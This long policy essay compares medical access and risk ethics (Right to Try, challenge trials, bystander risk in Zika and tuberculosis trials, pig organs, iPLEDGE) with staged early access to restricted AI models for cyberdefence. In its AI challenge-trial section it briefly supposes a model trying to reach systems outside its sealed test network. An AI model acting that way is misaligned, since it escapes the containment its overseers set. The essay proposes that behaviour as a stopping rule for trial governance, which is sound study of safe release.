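The main argument for the law is that the decision should belong to patients rather than regulators. Lopez (2026), in *Statement on the Right to Try for Individualized Treatments*, argues that patients fighting for their lives should not have to "beg the federal government for permission". Lopez works at the Goldwater Institute, which campaigned for the state laws that preceded the federal one. On this view, even a regulator that approves 99% of requests should not have the power to refuse one, and low use of the law does not refute the principle.

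Opponents of right-to-try laws doubted from the start that they would help patients. In a joint statement included in Genetic Literacy Project's *‘Dangerous precedent’* (2018), four former FDA commissioners saw no evidence that the bills then before Congress would meaningfully improve access. The American Society of Clinical Oncology, which represents cancer doctors, objected that such laws ignore important protections for patients without getting them more drugs. Such critics fear that the laws give false hope to dying patients, who may hear of a new right and then find that no company will supply the drug.

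Another argument for oversight is that the FDA has safety data that patients and their doctors may lack. Alison Bateman-House, who studies access to unapproved drugs at New York University, told FactCheck.org that the agency holds confidential data from a drug's trials and from other patients' treatment. It can use the data to make a company change a risky treatment plan. A patient and doctor acting alone may never learn that other patients had trouble at the same dose. This weakens the argument from autonomy, because patients exercise autonomy less well when they choose without available facts about the danger.

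Experience so far favours the critics on access. In a survey of 238 community cancer doctors cited by FactCheck.org, 46% had tried to use expanded access and only 14% had tried Right to Try. Some supporters now accept that the law has failed in practice. Jeffrey Singer calls it "a permission slip that rarely translates into access" in the Cato Institute article *Patients Have a Right To Try. Why Can't They Use It?* Another Cato piece blames conditions that the law didn't change, including companies' unwillingness to supply drugs and their worries about liability. Singer and Bateman-House agree that the campaign helped by making more people aware of expanded access.

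### Laws for individualised treatments

The newest laws concern treatments that doctors design for one person's genes. The 2018 Act suits these treatments poorly because it requires a completed phase 1 trial, and such a treatment may have only one possible user. *Biggs Introduces Right to Try Bill* (Rossmann, 2026) reports that 17 states have passed a "Right to Try 2.0" law for these treatments. *Why you can't use your right to try*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that companies taking part in these state schemes do so at their own risk.

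In June 2026 Senator Ron Johnson and Representative Andy Biggs introduced a federal version, which would also cover severely debilitating diseases. *Sen. Johnson Introduces Right to Try for Individualized Treatments Act* (Office of Sen. Ron Johnson, 2026) quotes another sponsor, Representative Diana Harshbarger, as saying that patients need a "clear, durable path" to such treatments. The FDA had published draft guidance in February on how developers might get individualised therapies approved, but an agency can withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

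Experts told KFF Health News that patients can already get individualised drugs through expanded access, and that price is a bigger obstacle than the FDA. If they are right, the new bill repeats the mistake of the 2018 Act by removing a barrier that stops few people.

Montana has gone further than the federal bill would. In 2023 it stopped requiring patients to be terminally ill, and in 2025 it passed a law that lets licensed clinics sell drugs that have completed only phase 1 trials, even to people who are not seriously ill.

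### Which AI users could show need?

Unlike a typical early user of AI, a dying patient has run out of good alternatives and personally bears most of the drug's risk. A bank that wants Claude Mythos 5.2 can have a public model review its code, pay experts to attack its systems, or apply to OpenAI instead. If a thief takes over the bank's Mythos account, many of the victims will have no connection to the bank. The argument for Right to Try is that people may risk their own lives, which does not justify the bank putting others at risk.

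Some AI users could still pass a test of need modelled on expanded access. Applicants would have to explain what serious harm they face and how soon, what they have already tried, and why the restricted model would do better. Anthropic and OpenAI now focus on who the applicant is and what work they do.

The strongest candidate for early access is a volunteer who maintains software that hospitals and banks depend on and learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in it. The threat is serious and immediate, the volunteer may be unable to afford a security firm, and a public model's filters may block some of the necessary work. A hospital would also qualify during a ransomware attack, but it could not wait long. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for basic defensive access within two days, whereas the FDA can authorise emergency treatment during a phone call.

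A power company would have a weaker claim if it had no sign of an impending attack and could afford other defences. Anthropic instead selected Project Glasswing's members mainly for their importance to others. A large software company with its own security team might fail a strict test of need even though its patches would protect millions of people. Need would therefore be a poor sole criterion for AI access. It would work better as a second route for small defenders whom a list based on importance leaves out.

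An applicant can also need a tool without being competent to use it. In expanded access, a licensed physician directs the treatment, so the patient doesn't have to know how to use the drug. The nearest equivalent in AI is a managed service, in which a vetted security firm runs the model for a client. A volunteer maintainer could get help this way without direct access to the dangerous model.

An AI user's need for special access can disappear quickly. Mythos Preview had no public alternative in April 2026, but once Claude Fable 5 came out in June, defenders needed special access only for tasks that Fable 5's filters blocked. The FDA usually limits a single patient to one course of treatment with an unapproved drug. An AI developer could likewise grant access for a single emergency and ask for a new application for any further access.

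The rule that early access must not interfere with trials is harder to copy, because general release of an AI model does not depend on passing a trial set by a regulator. For the largest drug programmes, the company must also be actively seeking approval, which keeps early access from becoming a permanent substitute for it. An AI developer might never intend to release some dual-use capabilities to everyone, and might be right not to, so it would need another reason to keep gathering evidence about the model. One option, drawn from the three drug programmes, is to require more evidence each time the group with access grows. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had to show how Mythos Preview had performed with its first 50 or so organisations before adding 150 more.

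Drug companies and AI developers also have different incentives to grant early access. A drug company that supplies an unapproved drug to patients can generally recover its costs but not make a profit, and a bad outcome may hurt its main product. An AI developer can charge early users a commercial price and learn from their work. In medicine, the problem has mostly been that companies refuse too often, but an AI scheme would also have to guard against developers approving too many users.

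## How are trials that deliberately infect volunteers justified?

Unlike patients in expanded access, most volunteers in a challenge trial get no medical benefit from taking part. The case for such a trial therefore depends on how much other people could gain from the knowledge, and on whether the risk is low enough for researchers to ask anyone to accept it.

Doctors have infected people on purpose since at least 1796, when Edward Jenner gave an eight-year-old boy cowpox and then exposed him to smallpox to show he was immune. Some later experiments were appalling. Nazi doctors infected concentration camp prisoners with malaria and typhus. In the 1950s and 1960s, researchers at Willowbrook State School in the US gave hepatitis to children with intellectual disabilities.

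Modern infection trials have a good safety record. *Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)* (Nord-Bronzyk, Young and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 276 trials from 1980 to 2021, with more than 15,000 participants, that found 24 serious adverse events and no deaths or permanent damage. But researchers chose the diseases and the volunteers to keep the danger low, so the record doesn't show that infecting people is safe in general.

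### How a challenge trial runs

Researchers first choose a strain of the microbe, sometimes one they have weakened in the laboratory, and look for the smallest dose that reliably infects people without making them very ill. National Geographic's *Young adults are volunteering to get COVID-19* describes a 2015 study that exposed 46 healthy people to influenza to find the dose that would give at least 60% of them a mild to moderate infection.

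Volunteers go through extensive screening. For the influenza trial in *Accelerating Influenza Research*, they had heart, lung and blood tests, and the researchers accepted only people with few antibodies to the strain. Volunteers entered quarantine 48 hours before exposure so that staff could check for other respiratory illnesses.

To test a vaccine, researchers randomly give volunteers either the vaccine or a placebo, wait for the vaccine to take effect, and then expose everyone to the disease. About 100 people may be enough, whereas an ordinary phase 3 trial needs thousands because many participants never encounter the disease. Volunteers with a contagious infection stay in isolation until they can no longer pass it on, and doctors treat them if necessary and check on them for months afterwards.

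Isolation complicates the right to withdraw. US rules let research participants quit at any time without penalty, but *The ethics of challenge studies* (2015), a lecture at the US National Institutes of Health, points out that leaving a challenge trial may not always be safe. Volunteers need to know this before they agree to take part.

### The ethical conditions

Miller and Grady, two American bioethicists, published the first detailed guidance on infection trials in 2001. They asked whether a trial had a good scientific reason for infecting people, posed acceptable risks, and excluded or protected vulnerable groups. They also examined consent, payment, the right to withdraw, and isolation to protect others. They thought researchers should use only diseases that doctors can fully treat, such as malaria, or that pass without serious harm, such as the common cold.

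By the mid-2010s, ethicists were also asking for independent expert review, a published rationale, measures to stop infection from spreading beyond the study, and a system for compensating injured volunteers.

In 2020 a World Health Organization (WHO) working group adapted these ideas to the pandemic. *Key criteria for the ethical acceptability of COVID-19 human challenge studies*, by Jamrozik, Littler and colleagues, sets out eight criteria, all of which a trial must meet.

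| Criterion | What it required |
|---|---|
| Scientific justification | Results that matter for public health and that a less risky study could not produce as efficiently |
| Risks and benefits | Estimates, in numbers where possible, for volunteers, their contacts and society |
| Consultation | Discussion with the public, experts and policymakers, starting before the trial |
| Coordination | Early talks with regulators about how they would use the results |
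| Site | An experienced centre with access to intensive care |
| Participants | Healthy young adults at first, for example aged 18 to 30 |
| Review | A specialised independent committee as well as the usual ethics review |
| Consent | Tests of volunteers' understanding, and renewed consent when new facts emerge |

The working group wanted "virtually no doubt" that volunteers understood the risks. It also wanted researchers to infect the first volunteers one at a time, waiting for each infection to begin clearing before starting the next. WHO has since extended the guidance to other emergencies. According to CIDRAP's *Standard Operating Procedures*, the 2025 version has seven criteria and combines consultation and coordination into one.

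### The argument for coronavirus trials

In March 2020, experts expected a COVID-19 vaccine to take at least a year to 18 months. Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith (2020), in *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure*, proposed replacing the usual phase 3 trials with challenge trials. Their argument has five premises:

1. The pandemic would kill so many people that getting a vaccine even a few months sooner could save thousands of lives, and conceivably millions.
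2. Challenge trials could save those months. About 100 volunteers would show whether a vaccine worked, and a separate study would check its short-term safety in at least 3,000 people without deliberately exposing them.
3. Adults may accept serious risks for the benefit of others if they understand them and choose freely, as volunteer firefighters and living organ donors do.
4. Researchers could keep the added risk low by choosing healthy people aged 20 to 45 who were likely to catch the virus anyway, and by guaranteeing them the best available care.
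5. Isolating volunteers while they were infectious would protect everyone else.

Critics mostly doubted that the risk was low and that the trials would save time. One objection was that COVID-19 had no cure, which would have ruled the trials out under the 2001 guidance. Jamrozik and colleagues replied that researchers already run challenge trials with rhinovirus and dengue, which have no specific treatment. Miller later dropped the requirement too, writing with Moreno in *Human Infection Challenge Experiments* (2021) that there is no reason to insist on a treatment if the risk is low enough.

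This is a reasonable change, since a cure is only one way of reducing risk. Miller and Moreno cite estimates that 0.03% of healthy volunteers in their twenties would die and 1.1% would need hospital care. In a trial that infected 100 people, there would be about a 3% chance of a death, and roughly one volunteer would go to hospital.

Those estimates could not cover long-term harm from a disease that was only months old. Eyal and colleagues could reply that many volunteers would catch the virus anyway and would be safer catching it under medical supervision. But the Willowbrook researchers had also argued that the children would probably get hepatitis anyway. An important difference is that the coronavirus volunteers were adults who could refuse. Still, adults may also face a high risk of infection because of injustice, and Jamrozik and colleagues wanted to exclude them for that reason. The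 reply also depends on predicting who would catch the virus outside the trial, because a volunteer who would otherwise have avoided it until a vaccine arrived takes on the whole risk.

The prediction that challenge trials would save time proved the least accurate. By the end of 2020, large field trials had shown that two mRNA vaccines were highly effective, and Miller and Moreno find it hard to see how a challenge trial could have produced that result sooner. Researchers would first have had to prepare a strain and find a safe dose. Evans (2020), in *Human Infection Challenge Studies*, had warned that there had to be some expectation that people would actually get a vaccine faster, not just a possibility.

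In March 2020, however, nobody knew that the field trials would finish so quickly. They depend on people catching the disease, so they would have taken longer if lockdowns had nearly stopped the virus from spreading. Eyal and colleagues did not ask anyone to pause phase 3 trials while preparing challenge trials. Their proposal was therefore sensible insurance, even though it proved unnecessary.

### The first COVID-19 challenge study

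The UK government commissioned a COVID-19 challenge programme in 2020. According to *Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study*, the first volunteers started in March 2021, when effective vaccines already existed. The study's main purpose was to find a dose that would infect more than half of the volunteers without making them seriously ill, and it did not test a vaccine. Chiu and Hampshire (2025), in *Response to comment about article ‘changes in memory and cognition’*, write that the WHO criteria guided the study's design and that the team consulted the public extensively.

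Killingley, Mann and colleagues describe a cautious start to their study in *Safety, tolerability and viral kinetics during SARS-CoV-2 human challenge*. The 36 volunteers, aged 18 to 29, received nose drops containing a tenth of the starting dose of virus that a WHO advisory group had recommended. They stayed in single rooms with negative air pressure, which keeps contaminated air from escaping, and staff monitored them around the clock.

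The researchers exposed three people first and then seven more. Anyone in these two groups who became infected received remdesivir, an antiviral drug, as a precaution. After an independent safety board reviewed the results, the researchers stopped giving the drug and exposed another three people, followed by groups of seven, seven and nine. For these later volunteers, they defined the signs that would trigger emergency treatment, such as a persistent fever or a blood oxygen level of 94% or less, but nobody needed the treatment.

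The final results are in Killingley, Mann and colleagues' *Safety, tolerability and viral kinetics during SARS-CoV-2 human challenge in young adults* (2022). Of the 34 people in the main analysis, 18 (53%) became infected. The analysis left out two others who had developed antibodies before exposure. Sixteen of the 18 had mild to moderate symptoms, and 15 lost some or all of their sense of smell or found it distorted. There were no serious adverse events. Quarantine lasted at least 14 days, and some infected volunteers had to stay up to five days longer because their swabs still showed too much virus. In the earlier version of the paper, five people still reported some smell disturbance after six months, although only one had a measurable loss.

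The study also produced useful knowledge. Infected people could carry large amounts of virus without symptoms, and their noses still contained live virus about 10 days after exposure on average. The researchers calculated that rapid tests twice a week could detect an infection before a person had produced 70% to 80% of their live virus.

Eighteen infections are too few to reveal rare harms. Even if 15% of such infections caused serious harm, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 18 people. Killingley and colleagues acknowledge that only larger studies could detect rare events.

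### Is there a limit to the risk a volunteer may accept?

Ethicists disagree about whether researchers should ever turn away a willing, well-informed adult because a trial is too dangerous. The Nuremberg Code, which judges wrote in 1947 after the trial of Nazi doctors, forbids experiments that researchers have reason to expect will kill or disable someone. It allows a possible exception when the researchers are also subjects. One researcher who served as a subject in the US Army's yellow fever experiments of 1900 died.

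Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues compare three approaches. One is to base a limit on other risks that society allows. David Resnik, for example, proposes a maximum 1% chance of serious harm such as death or permanent disability. Living organ donors face a 0.03% to 0.5% risk of death. But the limit depends heavily on which risk is used for comparison, since the chance of dying in a car crash in the US is about 1 in 95 over a lifetime and at most 1 in 300,000 for an ordinary trip. Society may also allow some risks that it shouldn't.

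Another approach is to ask the public. In a UK survey, members of the public were less willing than experts to let volunteers take part in risky trials. Consultation can reveal risks that researchers have overlooked and help maintain trust, but it takes time, and the public may be misinformed.

The third approach sets no maximum risk and requires only that the benefits justify the risks. In one version, a high-risk trial's expected benefit to the population must be 1,000 times its expected harm to participants, and above a 1% risk this ratio grows with the square of the risk. If both sides are measured in lives, a 1% risk of death requires an expected 10 lives saved per volunteer, and a 10% risk requires 10,000, which few trials could ever achieve.

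Some philosophers object that any cap on risk is paternalistic, since adults may climb dangerous cliffs if they want to. Steuwer (2024), in *The Challenge for Coronavirus Vaccine Testing*, replies that researchers do more than leave people alone, because they ask volunteers to take a risk that would not exist without the trial, and they ask for the researchers' own purposes. Steuwer accepts sacrifices that are neither pointless nor excessive. A high risk of death for a tiny chance of ending a pandemic would be excessive even if the expected number of lives saved were enormous.

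Steuwer's distinction is persuasive and also applies to AI. A developer that supplies a dangerous model creates a risk for its users, so it cannot defend the release merely by saying they were free to refuse.

### Should volunteers be paid for risk?

The yellow fever volunteers received $200, about $8,000 in today's money, and another $500 if they became infected. In *Compensation for cures*, Anomaly and Savulescu (2019) argue that researchers should be free to pay any amount once a trial meets the other ethical conditions. Society lets miners and construction workers earn more for dangerous work, and on this view researchers exploit poor volunteers by paying them too little.

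Grady has argued that large payments can distort people's judgement and tempt them to hide medical problems. Anomaly and Savulescu answer that researchers can detect many such problems with medical tests. They also cite surveys in which larger payments did not make people worse at understanding risk. But these surveys used hypothetical offers, so they are weak evidence about someone who urgently needs the money. The NIH lecture cites research in which people motivated by money spent more time reading about the risks and understood them better.

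Early AI users usually pay the developer, although free credits can influence them much as being paid would. Anthropic's credits for Project Glasswing were unlikely to distort a large bank's judgement, but a volunteer software maintainer with no budget might find free access harder to turn down.

### What would an AI challenge trial look like?

An AI developer could copy much of this procedure. It might begin with a weakened version of a model, such as one that can find software flaws but not write code to exploit them. Three organisations could run it on sealed copies of their own networks, and the developer would wait for the results before admitting seven more. The developer would decide beforehand what would stop the trial, such as the model trying to reach a system outside the copy. An independent board would review each stage. Anthropic published no such rules when it expanded Project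 Glasswing.

Testing a weakened model is less informative than testing a reduced dose of virus, because a model with fewer abilities may behave differently from the full version, while a small dose still contains the same virus. Containment is also harder. Challenge volunteers can go home once they stop being infectious, but someone who has learned how to break into a widely used program will still know how after the trial. The first stages could avoid this problem by using old software whose flaws are already public and patched.

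A more basic difference is the purpose of the release. Researchers in a challenge trial create a hazard to answer a question, and without that question they could not justify infecting anyone. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to Glasswing's members mainly so that they could fix their software. That release has to be justified by the protection it provides, and what Anthropic learned from it is a secondary benefit.

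Some questions about AI resemble those that challenge trials answer. A developer might want to know whether skilled attackers can defeat its filters, or whether a model gives beginners dangerous new abilities. But the developer can often study both in closed tests, and the WHO criteria would require the safer method if it gave the same information.

The best candidate is a question about long-term real use, such as how often a model damages the networks it is supposed to protect. A developer could give the model to a random half of a group of willing power companies, then compare how many flaws each half fixed and how many failures each half had. To justify the risk as research, the developer would have to explain in advance what the answer could change, such as whether it would offer the model to other power companies.

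## What does medicine owe people who are put at risk without consenting?

Volunteers in a challenge trial agree to be infected, but they could infect other people who haven't agreed. Medical ethicists call these people bystanders or third parties, and US research rules give them very little protection. The rules cover "human subjects", meaning living people whom a researcher deals with directly to get information or samples, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. No regulation requires researchers to protect anyone else, according to *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021), the record of a workshop at the federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP).

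Speakers at the workshop gave examples of the gap. One university planned to pipe recycled washing water into the showers and toilets of some dormitory rooms. The students living there would consent and be told not to drink it, but their visitors would get no warning. A professor studying how managers respond to complaints sent 200 restaurants a false story about food poisoning, which put the jobs of cooks and waiters at risk. Nuclear weapons tests exposed nearly 125,000 residents of French Polynesia to excessive radiation, and none of them were research subjects.

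Ethics review boards do not reliably protect bystanders, because their task is to protect the people in a study. *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects* describes a dispute over whether boards should consider risks to third parties at all. Some writers doubt that they should, because the regulations do not mention such risks, while others appeal to a general duty to avoid causing harm. An injured bystander can sue, and US courts will ask whether the risk was reasonable, but by then the harm has happened.

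### The proposal to infect volunteers with Zika

In 2016 Zika, a mosquito-borne virus, was causing severe birth defects in Latin America, and there was no vaccine. Researchers proposed infecting healthy volunteers in the United States to test vaccines. The likely funders were two US government bodies, the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research and the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases. They asked an independent panel of nine experts whether such a trial could be ethical.

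The panel's report, *Ethical Considerations for Zika Virus Human Challenge Trials* (Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, 2017), treats the known risk to volunteers as comparable to the risk in early drug trials. Most infected adults have mild symptoms or none, but about 1 or 2 in 10,000 develop Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can cause paralysis.

The danger to fetuses was far greater. In a US registry of more than 400 pregnancies, 6% of infected women had a baby or fetus with birth defects, rising to 11% among women exposed in the first three months. A Brazilian study found some harm in 46% of infected women's pregnancies, compared with 11.5% of uninfected women's. At least 13 exposed babies had a normal head size at birth, but doctors diagnosed microcephaly (an abnormally small head) within a year.

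The virus could also reach a fetus by several routes. Mosquitoes can carry it between people, and people can pass it on through sex, pregnancy, birth and blood transfusions. It was present in breast milk, though nobody had shown that babies caught it that way. In Utah it had spread between a father and son in a way nobody could explain.

Researchers also did not know how long a volunteer would stay infectious. They had found Zika virus in semen up to 93 days after infection, and its genetic material after about six months. One woman caught Zika from her partner at least 34 days after he was infected. US health officials were advising men to wait six months before trying to conceive, but the proposed trial would have confined volunteers for only about two weeks.

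The panel considered several ways to contain the virus. Researchers could work in a region without the relevant mosquitoes and keep volunteers in hospital until they tested negative. They could also accept only people who were unlikely to become pregnant or get someone pregnant, such as women with long-acting contraceptive implants and celibate men.

The panel also suggested enrolling only women, even though the virus harms fetuses. A female volunteer can take pregnancy tests, use contraception and decide for herself whether to take the risk, whereas a male volunteer's partner may not know that she is at risk. Most known cases of sexual transmission had also been from men.

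Each measure had weaknesses. Several relied on volunteers to be honest about their own sex lives and to know about their partners'. Long confinement would be hard on volunteers and make recruitment difficult. The panel was also unsure whether a trial with all these restrictions could still answer the scientific questions.

### The near-zero standard

Shah and colleagues concluded that risks to third parties "are only reasonable if they can be reduced to near-zero". They gave three reasons for such strong protection:

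- Bystanders usually have not consented, may not know they are at risk, and may be unknown to the researchers.
- Some bystanders, such as children, have a limited ability to consent or to protect themselves.
- People react especially badly to risks they did not choose, so an infection outside the trial could damage public trust in research. Vaccine developers need that trust to recruit large numbers of healthy people.

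The argument from trust is the weakest basis for a duty to bystanders, because it would no longer apply if researchers could keep an infection secret. The other reasons concern what researchers would do to bystanders, so they apply whether or not anyone finds out.

The panel set its near-zero standard by comparing trials, without saying how small a risk has to be to count as near zero. In malaria and dengue challenge trials, researchers can keep volunteers isolated until they test negative, which leaves almost no risk to outsiders, so the panel reasoned that a Zika trial should protect them equally well. This comparison works for trials that resemble malaria trials, but it gives much less guidance when no similar trial exists or when isolation cannot remove the danger.

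Protecting outsiders can also restrict volunteers' freedom. Under the panel's recommendations, a volunteer who withdrew would stop providing data but might have to remain in isolation. The panel wanted a review board to approve the conditions for confinement beforehand and volunteers to have someone to contact if they thought their confinement was unjustified. If an outsider caught Zika because of the trial, the sponsor would owe that person free care and compensation for financial losses.

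### Why the panel advised waiting

The panel thought a Zika trial could be ethical in principle but would be premature in early 2017. Nobody knew enough about how the virus spread to be sure of protecting people outside the trial, and the benefits of a trial were uncertain.

Learning about the virus was not a sufficient reason to infect people, because researchers could learn much of the same from animals and from patients who already had it. Speeding up a vaccine would have been a better reason, but the panel found no sign that funders, drug companies or the FDA would wait for the results before making their decisions. The case for an infection trial would be strongest if the epidemic faded, since ordinary vaccine trials need people to catch the disease. At the time, several ordinary trials were still going ahead.

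Two researchers who had planned a Zika challenge trial reacted angrily. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, quotes one as saying they had been portrayed as mad scientists, although "we're on top of all these risks". Even if that was true of the known risks, no researcher could have planned for a route of infection that nobody had identified.

The facts changed within three years. Two members of the panel, Palacios and Shah, reported in *When could human challenge trials be deployed to combat emerging infectious diseases?* (2019) that people without high levels of virus could transmit Zika for roughly 30 days, not six months. Zika had also become too rare for a large field trial, and some companies had stopped working on it. Palacios and Shah thought a challenge trial could now be very valuable, provided it had independent review and a plan to protect bystanders. Researchers at Johns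 Hopkins University have since infected volunteers with Zika, beginning with women who were not pregnant.

The near-zero standard therefore delayed the trial rather than ruling it out, which gave scientists time to learn how long people stay infectious. But if the epidemic had continued, a later vaccine would have meant more children with disabilities.

The Zika panel existed only because the funders chose to appoint it. In *Contentious risks demand a new approach* (Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, 2018), most of the panel's members proposed a permanent system. According to UW Medicine's *Clinical trials' ethical liability*, funding agencies would keep a national list of reviewers, including ethicists, scientists, clinicians and patient representatives. The agencies would look for study proposals that put defenceless bystanders at substantial risk, or that involved contentious risks for a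 highly uncertain social benefit. A small group from the list would then assess each of these proposals and publish its opinion.

Shah complained that under the existing system "no one is on the hook" for bystanders. The proposal would give funders that responsibility, which makes sense because they can refuse to pay. But a funder that badly wants a result has a reason to overlook a warning sign, and a company that pays for its own trial might escape the system.

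### A tuberculosis trial as a test case

In *Exploring the ethics of tuberculosis human challenge models*, Rohrig, Morrison and colleagues (2023) provide numbers for testing the near-zero standard. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, and the only vaccine is about a century old and protects adults poorly. The researchers consider infecting 100 volunteers with a weakened strain, still under development, of the bacterium. They estimate that a challenge trial would save between 26,400 and 1.1 million lives over ten years, after allowing for a 50% to 90% chance that it would not speed up a vaccine.

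The main danger to outsiders would be latent infection. If treatment failed to clear every bacterium, a volunteer could go home healthy, then become ill and infectious years later.

Rohrig and colleagues give two conflicting estimates of this danger. In their text, the probability of a death outside the trial is 0.00000735%, or about 1 in 14 million, but in their table it is 2 to 6 in a million. Both estimates depend on guesses about a strain that does not exist yet, so it is safer to use the highest figure, 6 in a million.

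Whether a tuberculosis trial's risk to third parties counts as near zero depends on the comparison. Rohrig and colleagues describe the third-party risk in malaria and COVID-19 challenge trials as near zero because volunteers must test negative before they leave. They call the risk in tuberculosis trials "plausibly significant" because a volunteer might become infectious later. A panel might therefore reject the tuberculosis trial if it compared safeguards, but would probably accept it if it compared probabilities.

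Either approach would have been hard to apply to the original Zika proposal. Suppose, for illustration, that the trial had sent home 50 infectious men, each with a 1% chance of having a partner in early pregnancy. If each man had a 1% chance of infecting a pregnant partner, and 11% of those infections caused birth defects, the trial would have had about a 1 in 1,800 chance of harming a child. If the chance of infection were 50%, the risk would be about 1 in 36. In 2016 nobody knew which assumption was closer to the truth.

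### Should bystanders have to agree?

One alternative to requiring near-zero risk is to ask bystanders for permission. Jamrozik and Selgelid (2020), in *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings*, report that some ethicists, including the philosopher Margaret Battin and her colleagues, want researchers to seek informed consent from the individuals or communities at risk. This view is appealing because a participant's consent does not make a bystander's safety matter less.

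Steel (2026), in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, objects that this would give a veto to everyone a study affects. Nearly all research affects outsiders, even if it only makes parking harder near the clinic, so almost no research could go ahead. In the tuberculosis trial, researchers could not ask a stranger who might sit beside a volunteer on a train ten years later. They could still ask the people who live with the volunteer, which would be worth doing because those people spend the most time with the volunteer. Jamrozik and Selgelid note that reducing the risk to near zero would remove the need for such consent, though long isolation might burden volunteers heavily.

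Another objection is that requiring near-zero risk is too strict. Steel points out that people routinely impose small risks on others without asking them, as every driver does to pedestrians. Rohrig and colleagues compare the tuberculosis trial with donating a kidney and with driving from Los Angeles to New York and back, which carries a 22 in a million risk of death. But people choose those risks for themselves, so the comparisons are of little use in deciding what a bystander should have to accept.

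The risk that drivers impose on pedestrians is a better comparison. In 2023, about 7,300 pedestrians died on US roads, where people drove nearly 3.3 trillion miles. That is about one death per 450 million miles. At that rate, a single drive across the country has about a 6 in a million chance of killing a pedestrian, which is about the same risk that the entire tuberculosis trial would pose to outsiders.

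This is a good reason not to treat near zero as zero. Still, most people benefit from driving, and pedestrians can usually see the traffic, whereas a bystander in a rich country might never need a tuberculosis vaccine and could not know which fellow passenger to avoid.

The near-zero standard also applies regardless of how much good a trial might do, as *Bystanders, risks, and consent* (2020) observes about recent proposals. A tuberculosis trial that could save a million lives would have to meet the same limit on bystander risk as one that could save nobody. It would be more reasonable to let large benefits justify a little more risk, while keeping a firm limit on the risk to any one bystander.

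Lee and Eyal (2021), in *Do controlled human infection studies put bystanders at higher risk than conventional field trials?*, argue that critics of COVID-19 challenge trials should have worried more about the risk to bystanders from conventional field trials. A challenge trial has a few dozen participants in isolation, whereas a field trial has tens of thousands living normally. If 1% of participants behaved more riskily because of the trial, that would mean one person in a challenge trial of 100 and 300 people in a field trial of 30,000. Where good vaccines are already available, a field trial may also leave thousands of people on a placebo who would otherwise have been vaccinated, and they could then infect others.

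Lee and Eyal are right that critics should hold challenge trials and field trials to the same standard. But their comparison favours challenge trials only if isolation works. It worked for COVID-19, though a two-week stay might not have been enough for Zika. A badly contained challenge trial could also bring a disease somewhere new, while a field trial studies it where it is already spreading. For tuberculosis, a field trial would not give anyone a latent infection on purpose, so it could well be safer for outsiders even though it is larger.

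Steel argues that communities in democratic states have usually given permission already. They have a right to set the rules for research, and they exercise it by electing governments that make and enforce the law. Researchers who follow the law therefore have the community's permission. Consulting local people can still make a study more useful and more respectful, but researchers don't need separate permission from them.

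Steel supports this by asking who would get to vote. A French trial tested whether an antibiotic could prevent sexually transmitted infections in gay men. Gay men outside the trial had a stake in its results, but so did everyone else who might face antibiotic-resistant infections. It is not obvious who belongs to the affected community, and an elected government at least represents a broad range of people.

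Steel makes an exception for groups that their government excludes or abuses. With these groups, researchers should reason as doctors do when a patient is unconscious and has no relatives to consult. They may go ahead with urgent, uncontroversial research, such as testing cheap roof coatings that keep homes cool, but should hold back if the community might object to the study's aims.

This is a convincing reply to people who want a local referendum on every trial, but it is much less helpful for deciding how much risk to allow. As Steel acknowledges, US research rules set no specific limit on the risk to bystanders. The tuberculosis trial would therefore have the same legal permission if its risk to outsiders were 6 in a thousand instead of 6 in a million. Few voters or legislators have considered the question, so their silence is weak evidence that they approve. One country's voters also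 can't give permission for people abroad, whom an infection may reach too.

### Pig organs and the recipient's contacts

Xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs or tissue into people, poses a risk that nobody can yet calculate. A pig virus might infect the patient, adapt to humans and spread. A dying patient may be willing to accept almost any danger, but the patient's family and the wider public would share the risk of infection.

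The US Public Health Service addressed the problem in a 2001 guideline. Under it, recipients should accept lifelong monitoring, provide blood samples, report unexplained illnesses and never donate blood. They should also tell household members and sexual partners, including future partners, about the possible risk. Hospitals and sponsors should keep samples and records for 50 years so that investigators can trace an infection that appears long after surgery.

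Under these rules, close contacts learn about the danger, which bystanders to a trial often do not. A partner can then take precautions or watch for symptoms. But partners can refuse the risk only by staying away from the patient, which is hardly a free choice, and strangers cannot refuse it.

Lifelong monitoring also conflicts with the right to leave a study. A recipient can stop attending appointments, and a hospital can do little to stop them. Monitoring is meant to detect a virus early enough to keep it from spreading. Even if everyone cooperates, it cannot prevent the first infection.

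The first transplant of a gene-edited pig heart into a living patient showed why doctors need more than one safeguard against pig viruses. David Bennett received the heart in Maryland in January 2022 and died two months later. Doctors found a pig virus in him that screening of the donor animal had missed. Nobody else is known to have caught it. In addition to screening, some developers now edit pigs' genes to disable viruses that are part of the animals' own DNA.

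### Drugs that can harm a fetus

Restricted drug distribution has a longer record of giving consenting people something that can hurt others. Isotretinoin treats severe acne, and thalidomide treats a blood cancer and a complication of leprosy. Both can cause severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide after doctors prescribed it for morning sickness in the late 1950s and early 1960s. The FDA allows both drugs, but only through systems that control who prescribes, dispenses and takes them.

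The US system for isotretinoin, iPLEDGE, began in 2006. Doctors, pharmacies and patients had to register. A patient who could become pregnant needed two negative pregnancy tests before starting treatment and another every month. She had to use two forms of contraception or commit to abstinence, and answer questions to show that she understood the danger. The pharmacy could supply no more than 30 days of pills at a time, and only after checking that the system had authorised it.

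Women still became pregnant while taking isotretinoin. In 2019 Tkachenko and colleagues counted 6,740 such pregnancies in reports to the FDA from 1997 to 2017. The number peaked at 768 in 2006 and was between 218 and 310 each year from 2011 onward. It is hard to say how much of this fall is due to iPLEDGE, because the number of reports also depends on how many people take the drug and how often doctors report a pregnancy.

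A 2011 comparison by Shin and colleagues is less encouraging. Among patients of Kaiser Permanente, a large health provider in California, they found 2.7 exposed pregnancies per 1,000 courses of treatment under iPLEDGE and 3.1 under the looser system it replaced, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A pharmacy that withholds pills from anyone without a recent pregnancy test still cannot make patients use contraception at home.

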